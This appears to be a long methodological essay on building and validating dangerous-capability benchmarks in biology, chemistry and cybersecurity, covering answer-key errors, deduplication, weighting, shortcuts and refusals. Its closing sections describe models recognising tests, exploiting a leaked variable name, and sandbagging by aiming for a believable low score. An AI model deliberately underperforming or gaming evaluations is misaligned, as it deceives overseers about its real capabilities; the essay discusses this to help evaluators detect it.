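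Both question sets started from real documents, but the answers in AttackSeqBench are further removed from them. A Deep Ignorance question depends on one abstract that a person can read in a minute. In AttackSeqBench, a mistake in extracting the sequence can lead to several wrong answer keys, and someone would have to read the whole report to notice the mistake.

Large question sets are even harder to check. *BioProBench* contains over 550,000 tasks based on 27,000 human-written protocols. At one minute per task, an expert would need more than 9,000 hours to check them all.

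### What happens when models write the questions

Models can leave cues in the wording that give away the answer. To make questions with the answer "no", Ma and colleagues sometimes changed "before" to "only after", or "after" to "only before". If few of the "yes" questions contain the word "only", a model can score well by answering "no" whenever the word appears. Builders can fix this by adding "yes" questions with the same phrases.

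Invented answer keys are harder to spot. Three security experts answered a sample of AttackSeqBench questions and matched the key 51% of the time on broad types of action, 71% on specific techniques, and 64% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get about half. Ma and colleagues conclude that the questions are challenging. The experts rated the questions highly for clarity and for having an answer that the report supports, which is some evidence for this conclusion, but faulty keys would also produce low scores. The experts should see each key after answering and say whether they accept it.

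Deniz and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the answers from outside sources. For factual questions, the answer has to follow from a Wikipedia passage. Each question must also stay on topic and pass a quality check by a model. A wrong passage still gives a wrong answer key, but people can look up the passage.

A model may also have an advantage on questions that it or a closely related model wrote, because they suit its knowledge and phrasing. Deniz and colleagues call this self-enhancement bias. To avoid it, they keep the tested models away from the answer keys and use separate groups of models to adjust the difficulty and select the final questions. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how large the bias would have been without them.

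Builders can estimate how much models benefit from questions written by their own family by having two model families write half the questions each. Suppose model A beats model B by 80% to 76% on the half that A's family wrote, and B beats A by 74% to 70% on the other half. Each model leads by four points on its own family's questions, so a test written by only one family could have favored the weaker model or shown a gap between equal ones. With a few hundred questions, though, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

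Using one model family also limits what evaluators can find with the test. A model can't easily write good questions about material it hasn't learned, and other models in the same family probably have many of the same gaps.

### Rebuilding past events and known flaws

To turn a known software flaw into a task, builders install the vulnerable version in an isolated environment, set a goal, and write a program that checks whether the model has reached it. They confirm that a known attack passes the check and that the same attack fails after they install the patch. These tasks are more realistic than written questions, but the solution may be public, and old software can be difficult to run.

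CVE-Bench is a set of 40 tasks based on real flaws in web applications. OpenAI could run only 34 of them when it tested GPT-5.5, because it had difficulty moving the test to its own systems. CVE-Bench also provides two quite different tests of the same software, depending on the prompt. One prompt gives only the general goal, so the model has to find the flaw, while the other describes the flaw. OpenAI gave only the goal and withheld the source code.

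The bigger worry is that a model may have memorized the answers from its training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI then tested models on 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public too recently to be in the training data (*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on these flaws, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

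Memorised solutions may explain some of that drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and 20 is a small sample. Astra wasn't relying only on memory, because while working on the recent flaws it found two others that nobody had known about and used them in its attack.

Test conditions can affect scores even more than the choice of flaws does. xAI's Grok 4.5 report listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0% on CyberGym, another test based on known flaws, because the model had refused every task. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists the same model at 78.1%, because xAI switched to scores that other developers had measured without safeguards.

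Builders can avoid questions with public solutions by using unpublished results. OpenAI replays an unpublished 30-day experiment with viruses that infect bacteria. The model sees the results up to a certain day and predicts which mutations will appear next, and the later results serve as the answer key. A carelessly built test can still leak information about its answers. In an older test based on private laboratory results, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models worked out that only one did, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name.

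### A record for every adapted question

Developers often leave out the details needed to interpret an adapted test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA. Builders can make good reporting much easier by recording each change as they make it.

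Suppose a brewing quiz includes the question "A finished ale tastes of butter. What would probably have prevented this?" The options are keeping the beer warm for two more days before chilling it, adding the hops later, grinding the malt more finely, and boiling for less time. The first is correct, and 40 of 50 brewers choose it. But only 30 of the 50 know the answer. The other 20 rule out two options and guess between the remaining two, and 10 of them guess correctly.

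The builder removes the options and gives the question to another 50 brewers with similar experience. Again 30 know how to prevent the taste, but only 24 mention keeping the beer warm. The other six recommend healthier yeast, which also works but isn't in the answer key. The baseline falls from 80% to 48%, although the second group knows as much as the first.

If the same thing happens across a whole set of questions, a model that scores 60% on the short-answer version would be 20 points below the brewers' old baseline but 12 points above their new one. The human baseline for SecureBio's virology questions changed in a similar way. OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% when people chose a single answer, but the expert average is 22.1% when they have to mark every true statement.

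The record for the butter question, after the builder has corrected the key, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent item | Brewing Quiz, version 2.1, item 88, multiple choice |
| Change | Removed the four options |
| Reason | Brewers who didn't know the answer could rule out two options |
| New key | Keep the beer warm for about two more days before chilling, or use healthier yeast |
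| New baseline | 60% of 50 brewers, tested in November without options, regraded with the new key |
| Old baseline | 80% of 50 other brewers, valid only for the parent item |

The new baseline is 60% because the six brewers who suggested healthier yeast now get credit. Some of the model's answers may contain the same suggestion, so the builder has to regrade them with the same key before comparing them with the baseline.

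## Merging the sources into one corpus

Public, commissioned and adapted questions come in different formats and levels of difficulty, and many are rewordings of one another. To merge them, builders link every question to a stage of the coverage plan, remove duplicates, discard questions people can answer with a search engine, check the rest, and decide how much each part should count towards the score. Any of these steps can change what the corpus measures.

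### From over 7,000 candidates to 1,010

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers merged candidate items from three sources to build the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Recruits wrote prompts through a website, red teams produced more while playing the attacker, and the researchers searched existing datasets for the rest. In their first paper, Ackerman and colleagues had planned to give the recruits incentives and have them work from the queries in the team's schema.

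The three sources should make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Recruits who work through a list of tasks will cover all of them but may not think beyond the list. A red team has a goal and asks whatever questions come up while pursuing it. Existing datasets are cheap, but models may have trained on them.

According to the paper's abstract, the team started with over 7,000 candidates and kept 1,010 items. A secondary summary gives a more detailed but less certain breakdown: 7,775 candidates at the start, 2,371 after removing duplicates, 1,041 after a search filter, and 1,010 (13% of the original) after a final quality review.

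Removing duplicates caused the biggest loss, about 70% of the candidates. This isn't surprising if many people wrote prompts from the same list of queries. SecureBio, by comparison, kept almost two-thirds of the virology questions its experts drafted. Collecting prompts from many people is reasonable when each prompt is cheap, but a builder who wants 1,000 items this way should expect to need 7,000 to 8,000 candidates.

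### Duplicates in wording and in meaning

A pool of 7,775 candidates contains about 30 million pairs, so a program has to pick out the possible duplicates. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build web pages, did this in two passes. The first used SimHash, which turns each text into a short string of bits. Texts that share most of their words get nearly identical strings. The second used TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones.

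Cookie-Bench's second pass uses TF-IDF, which depends on shared words, though the paper calls the pass semantic. The pass would probably miss that "Why has my lager stopped fermenting?" and "What makes a bottom-fermented beer stall?" are the same question.

Embeddings are better at this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is:

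Similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value near 1 means the texts are probably about the same thing. *WebCompass* (2026), another web-design test, pooled requests from four sources and grouped their embeddings with k-means, which requires the user to choose the number of clusters in advance. If a builder then keeps one item from each cluster, that number also determines how many items remain, whether or not the discarded ones were duplicates.

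People still have to check the flagged pairs. Either method would flag "How long should this beer ferment at 8°C?" and "How long should this beer ferment at 18°C?" because they differ by one digit, but they have different answers. In troubleshooting questions, a single number often determines the answer. The Cookie-Bench team logged every merge and had experts audit a sample. The log matters because nobody can spot a wrongly deleted item by reading the finished corpus.

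Reviewers also choose which version to keep, and an item with a checked answer key and a human baseline is usually more useful than a better-worded one without them. They should also note how many sources produced the same question, because one that came from recruits, red teams and an old dataset might also occur to an attacker.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many questions are missing. Suppose recruits write 300 different questions about copying the secret beer, red teams write 200, and 60 questions are on both lists. The recruits found 30% of the red teams' questions. If they also found 30% of all the questions worth asking, there are about 1,000 such questions, and the two groups together have written 440 of them. The real total is probably higher, because both groups will have thought of the obvious questions first.

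### What a search filter keeps and loses

The same secondary summary says that lay testers had about 15 minutes of web search for each item, and that the team kept the items they couldn't answer this way. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), who describe a trial run of the benchmark in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons for keeping an item:

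- The answer may not be on the web.
- The question was too complex for simple searches and needed further analysis.
- The information was probably available, but finding all of it could take several hours.
- Ordinary search gave a wrong answer.

The filter brings the test closer to measuring uplift. A good answer is at least one that a hurried searcher didn't find, so Ackerman and colleagues treat high ratings in the trial as a sign of some uplift.

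But an attacker who plans for months can spend the "several hours" in the third reason, and can check a second website if the first is wrong. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares the model with everything publicly available, including scientific literature and community forums. Many items that pass a 15-minute filter would fail a filter based on that comparison. The 15-minute filter also judges each item separately, so it can remove fifty easy facts even if the model's real contribution would be to combine them.

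The number of testers also matters. If each lay tester has a 30% chance of finding an item's answer in time, the item stays in the set 70% of the time with one tester but only 34% of the time with three (0.7³). Builders should therefore report how many people tried each item, the date, the search tool and whether the tool showed AI-written answers.

Broken questions also pass the filter easily, because nobody can answer them. If 5% of the 2,371 items were faulty and all of them passed, they would make up 11% of the 1,041 that remained. The final review removed only 31 items, or 3%. That may have been enough, but the most careful review should come after the filter, when faulty items are more concentrated.

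A controlled study measures uplift much more directly. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Such a study is impractical for a thousand items, but a builder could give a random sample of 50 surviving items to people with a full day to search, and report how many they answered.

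### How operational security shrank

Filtering can undo a coverage plan because some topics are easier to search for than others. The trial results allow a rough estimate of the benchmark's coverage after filtering. For operational security, the reported percentages include 6.9%, 41.4% and 72.4%, which are consistent with 2, 12 and 21 answers out of 29. The same arithmetic for the other categories gives a total of about 1,228 answers, of which 318 are about production.

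Operational security thus accounted for about 2% of the graded answers, compared with 7% of the queries in the schema and 11% of the tasks. Production rose from 20% of the queries to 26% of the answers. Part of the shift may have arisen because the team combined two runs that often named different bacteria, so a question about a bacterium could count twice. This would also explain why the total is higher than the 942 answers Ackerman and colleagues report grading. But even out of 942, operational security's 29 answers would be only 3%.

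The category has only 29 answers, so its results mean little. None crossed the team's lower threshold on all three main measures of risk, compared with 10% of answers overall. If the category's true rate were 10%, zero out of 29 would still occur about one time in twenty, so the category may be no safer than the rest.

The remedy is to count the items for each stage again after the last filter and commission more for any stage that has too few, much as Marshall and colleagues did for BioTIER. The new items should go through the same filter and review as the old ones.

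### Grading 942 answers without answer keys

The benchmark's items are open-ended and have no answer keys. This makes the files less dangerous, but experts have to read every answer. Ackerman and colleagues used 15 experts in the trial. Some had PhDs in microbiology or related fields, and others knew about biodefence or covert operations. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 answers on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how hazardous the answer would be if published.

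That makes 3,000 to 6,000 readings, or roughly three to six per answer. If a reading takes five minutes, each model takes 250 to 500 hours of expert time. Ackerman and colleagues say this is slower than multiple choice but needs far fewer resources than red teaming. Three experts tried prototype software that sometimes skipped items, and all three switched to the older tool. Users of the older tool found long answers hard to read.

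A model could grade the responses instead, but the one Persaud and colleagues tested relied on rubrics. Writing rubrics for the biothreat items would create the hazardous answer keys the team had avoided.

The grading tools assigned answers to experts at random, so a specialist in covert operations might have rated an answer about growing bacteria. The team took the median rating for each answer and dropped any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it. If one microbiologist spots a fatal error that two other graders miss, this rule discards the microbiologist's rating. Ackerman and colleagues report that the rule moved the medians by less than 2%, but the microbiologist's rating would have had little effect on a median anyway. Assigning answers to experts in the relevant specialty would help more than any rule for outliers.

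The team then combined the ratings into a risk score:

Risk score = (1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × hazard + accuracy × completeness / 2)

The printed formula multiplies the last two terms, which would put a typical answer near 300. The reported average is 33, so the formula should almost certainly add them. Another weight lowers the score if the model refuses many items, so the score mixes refusal with capability.

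Other ways of combining the same ratings gave very different results. When an answer had to be hazardous, accurate and complete, 10% of answers crossed the lower threshold. When it was enough to be either hazardous or both accurate and complete, 48% did. (The breakdown by category gives 76% to 94% for this second rule, which can't average out to 48%. It looks as if accuracy alone was enough there.)

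Finally, the team converted the percentages into letter grades, and the model got a B+ at the lower threshold. Those grades fit the paper's conversion table only if its two columns are swapped. With the columns as labelled, the B+ becomes a C, and the paper suggests that a C at this threshold could be a reason not to release a model. Either the labels or the grades are wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse the system should find out which, and publish the separate ratings as well as the grade.

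### Weights and sampling error

Even with simple right-or-wrong items, the total depends on the weights. Suppose a model gets 88% on 1,273 easy items and 45% on 322 hard ones. (The scores are invented, but the sizes are those of WMDP's biology section and the original Virology Capabilities Test.)

Pooled score = (1,273 × 0.88 + 322 × 0.45) / 1,595 ≈ 79%

Equal weights = (0.88 + 0.45) / 2 = 66.5%

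If the builders had set a threshold of 75%, the model would cross it under one method but not the other. The pooled score also doesn't show which skill has changed. It rises by 4 points whether the model gains 5 points on the easy items or 20 on the hard ones, though the gain on the hard items would be far more worrying.

Pooling the questions gives the larger set more weight simply because it has more questions. Weighting the sets equally is at least a deliberate choice, but it assumes that they are equally important. It is better to take the weights from the coverage plan, fix them before running any model, and report the result under one or two alternative weightings so that readers can see whether the conclusion changes.

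Equal weighting makes the score less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points for the pooled score above and 2.9 for the equally weighted score, half of which depends on only 322 items.

These margins assume that the items are independent. For a score of 70% on 1,010 independent items, the calculation is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,010) ≈ 2.8 points

But merged corpora contain many related items, such as several questions about one protocol or twenty that depend on reading the same sugar gauge. If items come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.67 and the margin becomes 4.7 points. The 1,010 items then give about as much precision as 361 independent ones. Ignoring the grouping could therefore make a doubtful five-point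 gain between two models look solid.

Meta points out that its intervals combine uncertainty from the test's limited number of questions with uncertainty from the model's answers, which can vary each time it gets the same question. Running the model more times reduces only the second kind, and reducing the first requires more groups of questions.

### Meta's separate columns

Builders can also avoid a single total. For its Code World Model, Meta sorted its biology and chemistry tests by how sensitive they are and what they measure, and reported a score with an interval for each test:

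| | Public | Private, dual-use | Private, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | WMDP, LitQA | Virology Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, Human Pathogen Capability Test |
| Experimental design | BioLP-bench, ProtocolQA, SeqQA | None | Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

(LitQA and SeqQA are the parts of LAB-Bench on scientific papers and biological sequences.)

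The layout makes gaps easy to see. Meta had no private dual-use test of experimental design, and a pooled score would have hidden that.

It also preserves differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were almost level on WMDP's biology questions but scored 27.3% and 40.7% on the 101 text-only virology questions. If Meta had pooled the two tests by item count, they would have scored about 82% and 83%, which would have hidden the 13-point gap in practical virology.

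The drawback of separate scores is that they don't determine what to do. Meta's decision was easy because its model scored no higher than other open models on any test. If it had matched them on the public tests but beaten them on the high-risk ones, the scores alone wouldn't have settled whether that was acceptable. A builder who reports separate scores should decide beforehand which of them would be enough on its own to block a release.

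### Testing whether two sets measure the same thing

Separate scores can still count the same skill twice. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a quick check called effective dimensionality. It starts with a table that has a row for each test or item and a column for each model. The builder subtracts each row's average, so that difficulty drops out, and uses a standard matrix calculation to split the remaining variation into independent directions. If λᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, then:

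Effective dimensionality = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

If one direction accounts for all the variation, the effective dimensionality is 1, and all the rows rank the models the same way. Three tests whose variation splits into shares of 80%, 15% and 5% have one of about 1.5.

Sha and Zhao applied this to a public leaderboard that averages six tests over 4,576 models and got 1.7. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same ranking twice. When they drew random weights for the six tests, the leaderboard's top model lost first place 38% of the time.

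Topic labels have proved a poor guide to variety. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but its effective dimensionality is only 1.1 when scored by subject. By the same measure, 100 coding tasks that used a single software library were almost as varied as 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. A biology corpus with nine categories may therefore measure far fewer than nine skills.

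The check has limits, some especially important for dangerous capabilities. The number can't exceed the number of models, and Meta's report compares only four. It tends to be too high with right-or-wrong items, so Sha and Zhao recommend it for spotting redundancy rather than counting skills. It also depends on which models are in the table. Scores on the leaderboard's MATH and MuSR tests had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selection of 188.

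A set that looks redundant among ordinary models can also measure something distinct in models that have been deliberately altered. Among ordinary models, scores on WMDP's biology questions probably rise and fall with general knowledge, so a builder might drop the set to save money. But when Li and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its WMDP biology score fell far more than its overall MMLU score. Before dropping a set, builders should therefore include some models with filtered training data or removed knowledge in the comparison.

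## Checking that the questions measure the capability

A corpus can have good coverage and sensible weights and still give a misleading score, because a model may get some questions right without the tested knowledge and lose marks on others where the answer key is wrong. Builders should run five checks before anyone uses a score, starting with the automated ones so that experts don't spend time on flawed questions a program could have caught.

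| Check | What the builder does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Options only | Shows a model the answer options without the question | The model scores well above chance |
| 2. Simple rules | Always picks the longest option, or the first | A rule beats chance by more than sampling error |
| 3. Blind answers | Has experts answer without seeing the key | Experts disagree with the key, or with each other |
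| 4. Item statistics | Runs many models of known strength | Stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones |
| 5. Repeated runs | Asks each question several times, then reorders the options | Answers change often, especially after reordering |

### How shortcuts inflate a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest:

Score = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%

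Now suppose 30% of the questions contain a shortcut that the model always finds, and that these are spread evenly over what it knows and doesn't know:

Score = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 68.5%

The standard correction for guessing doesn't fix this. It turns 55% back into 40%, but it turns 68.5% into 58%, which makes the model seem to know 45% more than it does.

Careful writers often give away the correct answer by accident. A specialist adds conditions to the correct option so that colleagues can't object to it, and leaves the wrong ones short. A brewing question might offer "old hops", "too much malt", "a dirty glass" and "a drop in temperature, which can make the yeast go dormant until someone warms the tank". Most people would pick the last one without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues got 46% on WMDP's biology section by always choosing the longest answer. With 1,273 questions,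 random guessing should score between about 23% and 27%.

A model can score high on the options-only check without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may work out the missing question from the options and then answer it properly. The toolkit therefore has three models answer from the options and guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. GPT-5, its best judge of whether the questions match, agreed with human labels 82% of the time, so a person should still check the flagged items.

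Repaired question sets need checking too. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with wrong options written by a language model, introduced implausible options and questions with more than one right answer.

Questions without answer options can have shortcuts too. Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, gave AI agents raw genetic sequencing data to analyse. If a filename or sequence header hinted at the organism, an agent could often report the expected answer without running any analysis, so the team had to remove every such clue. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) estimates that three leading models took shortcuts in about 37% of solutions in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. These figures are rough because only one expert labelled each solution in the human check.

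### The audit of WMDP's biology questions

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published an audit of all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They showed three models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Memorised questions can't easily explain these scores, because Llama 3.3 did best and its reported training data ends before WMDP's release.

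All three models picked the right option on 405 questions, or 31.8%, compared with about 20 questions expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a stricter subset, WMDP-Bio Robust. The 1,076 questions they also ran without options must include at least 208 of the 405, but removing the options prevents models from finding the answer by comparing them.

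They then tested their own models, with and without filtered training data:

| Training data | All 1,273 | The 405 | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model seems to answer 37% of the full set from knowledge, but only 24% of the stricter set. Filtering also has a smaller benefit on the stricter set, where the strong filter lowers the score by 8.5 points, compared with 13 on the full set.

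The middle column, however, shows that removing biology from the training data lowered the model's score on the 405 questions by 24 points, which shouldn't have happened if they required no biology. Perhaps the cues only help a model that was trained on the vocabulary. Or perhaps many of these questions are sound but easy, for instance because the correct option is the only true statement of the four. The audit didn't test whether the models could guess the missing question, so it can't separate these cases. The 868 questions are probably cleaner than the full set, but they are also harder, and a builder should report scores on both sets.

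A newer paper, *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), uses nearly the same name, "WMDP-Bio-Robust", for an 811-item set that it describes as a paraphrased variant. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that picks an option in one step instead of writing text. JEV scored 85.2% on WMDP's biology questions and 80.1% on WMDP-Bio-Robust. Comparing that 80.1% with a score on the 868 questions would require first checking that the items are the same.

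### Wrong answer keys

Some wrong answer keys are obvious on inspection. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites an MMLU question that asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. The keyed answer is the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct option is a sudden drop in the animals that serve as food.

Questions written by experts can still have wrong answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. The exam's makers later checked for themselves and estimated the error rate at 18%.

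In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the exam. They confirmed 668, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some corrections changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the test results give a better estimate of how many questions had errors that do. After the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 38 points higher on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points higher on all text questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about a quarter of the text questions. The same calculation for the other six models in the results table gives between 24% and 29%.

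The corrections raised scores by 8 to 12 points but left the seven models in the same order on the full exam. The faulty version was therefore good enough for ranking the models, but it could mislead someone checking whether a model had reached a capability threshold, which depends on the score itself.

Physics question sets have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* repaired 29 of the 50 questions in an expert-written set on condensed matter and discarded one more. On some other sets, the main problem was the grading program. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed it as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

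A question can also have several right answers. Some tasks in LABBench2 ask for a genetic sequence that meets certain conditions, and many sequences could meet them. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the answer key as one valid solution and checks whether the model's sequence meets the conditions.

A wrong key puts a ceiling on the score. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer gets:

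Highest truthful score = 1 − e

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge can score at most 90%. If 29% are wrong, it can score at most 71%, so it would never cross a danger threshold of 75%. Wrong keys therefore tend to make models look safer than they are, while shortcuts make them look more dangerous. The two errors can partly cancel out, but nobody will know by how much.

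Having experts answer questions without seeing the key is the best way to find wrong keys, but few builders can afford to do this for every question. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) picked the 40 multiple-choice questions on which models had scored highest and lowest. They mixed these together, so that reviewers couldn't tell easy from hard, and sent them to experts from other research groups. The reviewers flagged 21, and the team withheld those and reported results on the remaining 359 of its 380 questions. Including the easy questions was a good idea, because a question with a wrong key can look easy if models make the same mistake as its writer. But the other 340 questions got no second review, and they probably contain more faults, since about half of the reviewed questions had them. Reviewing a random sample of the 340 would have given an estimate of how many.

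### Item statistics

Models' answers can help experts decide which questions to check. The simplest method is to review the questions that almost every model gets wrong, which takes only a handful of models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, people reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In one high-school exam, 2 of the 25 multiple-choice answer keys were wrong. Most of the other flagged questions were just hard or needed an image.

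With many models, a builder can separate hard questions from faulty ones. On a hard question, stronger models do better than weaker ones. On a question with a wrong key, stronger models often do worse, because they are more likely to give the true answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turn this into a test with a formula from educational testing:

P(match with key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

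Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply results change with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weakest models match the answer key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the version with d = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often, so the key may be wrong.

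One study ran 114 models on seven public tests. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys. This figure is based on GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' judgments, so it may not account for mistakes that all the models share. Many errors had been copied unchanged from older datasets, which is a risk for anyone who adapts questions. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, was right about 91.5% of its top 200 questions. I expect that is good enough for most builders.

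In dangerous-capability tests, the strongest models may also have the strictest safeguards, and a question they refuse will look just like one with a wrong answer key. Builders should remove refusals from the data before fitting any statistical model. They also shouldn't delete flagged questions without an expert's opinion, because doing so would inflate strong models' scores.

Known wrong keys can help detect contamination. One model in Land and Bikel's study gave the keyed answer on 78% of the questions whose keys they had flagged as wrong, against 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the test data or tuned it too closely to the test. A score higher than a model could get by answering every question correctly is also a reason to suspect contamination.

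### Repeated runs and reordered options

A total score can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave JEV each of WMDP's 1,987 cyber questions four times, moving every option to a new position each time. The total score varied by only 0.8 points, but JEV changed its answer on 37.4% of the questions. When they repeated each question four times unchanged, it changed its answer on 9.2%. For biology, it changed its answer on 10.6% of the questions when the options moved and 2.4% when the questions were unchanged.

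Most of the instability therefore came from the order of the options, and repeating the questions in the same order would not have revealed it. When JEV was uncertain, it tended to pick the first option. Averaging its answers over the four orders raised the cyber score by 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 points for averaging over four identical runs. JEV works differently from a chatbot, so other models may be more or less sensitive to order, but the check costs little to run. The main set of 19,060 calls cost 57 cents.

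Consistent results don't prove that a test is valid. Epoch AI reran GPQA on eight developers' models and got within 3 points of the developers' own scores every time, with no statistically significant differences. This is good evidence that the developers reported their scores honestly. If some of GPQA's answer keys are wrong, though, both sets of scores contain the same mistakes.

### What to do with refusals

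Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as right. If the threshold is 70%, whether the model crosses it depends on how the tester counts refusals. The 60% and 80% scores are still valid limits, because the model would score somewhere between them if it answered every question.

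Refusals hardly matter on some tests but matter far more on realistic tasks. When Meta ran WMDP, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones, and the other models refused none. Bhasin and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each of their 100 realistic tasks, and reported correct, incorrect and refused runs separately. Anthropic's models refused 18% to 31% of tasks, and xAI's never refused. OpenAI's refused 27% to 29% with one piece of agent software but only 8% to 9% with another, so refusal rates depend on the agent software as well as the model.

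Bhasin and colleagues leave refusals out of their main score. Opus 4.8 tied for first with 50.2%, but that score covers only 83 of the 100 tasks. If the other 17 counted as failures, its score would be at most 41.7%. They acknowledge that a model could raise its score by declining tasks it would probably fail, though they saw no sign of this. Comparing two models only on tasks that both attempted is fairer, but it leaves out the sensitive tasks that are most important to test.

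The better solution is to test a helpful-only version as well. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that the measured dangerous capabilities of open models increased substantially when their safeguards were removed, and that the increase was greater for larger models. Testers should compare the helpful-only version's results with a capability threshold, while the released version's results better show what an ordinary user will get. Outside testers depend on the developer to supply the helpful-only version, and they should ask how it was made, because the extra training could have damaged the model's skills.

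### Models that recognise the test

A model may realise that it is being tested and behave differently, which can raise or lower its capability score. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that think the user is testing their skills from models that think the user is testing whether they will refuse, and links the first belief to compliance. A model that recognises a capability test may therefore cooperate more than it would with a real user, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse questions it could answer.

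It is difficult to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared measures of this recognition across 37 open models, and only 1 of the 15 correlations between the measures remained significant. A model that looks unaware by one measure may therefore look aware by another. In one small model, the internal signals seemed to partly follow formatting rather than any clear idea of being tested. For these reasons, a builder can't rely on a single recognition test.

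A builder can at least change the formatting. Lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter are obvious signs of a test. So are hundreds of prompts built from one template, tidy problems with exactly one planted error, famous public questions, and file paths that contain the test's name. Real users give irrelevant details, forget important ones and ask follow-up questions. A builder can find the most obvious signs by mixing test items with harmless real requests and asking a model to tell them apart. The model will probably always recognize multiple-choice questions, which is a reason to include some tasks in another format.

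The more serious worry is that a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A crude attempt is easy to spot because it scores below chance. On questions with four options, a model that knows 40% of the answers, avoids all of them and guesses on the rest would score about 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%, compared with 25% for guessing on every question. A cleverer model would aim for a believable score, so its total would not show that it was sandbagging.

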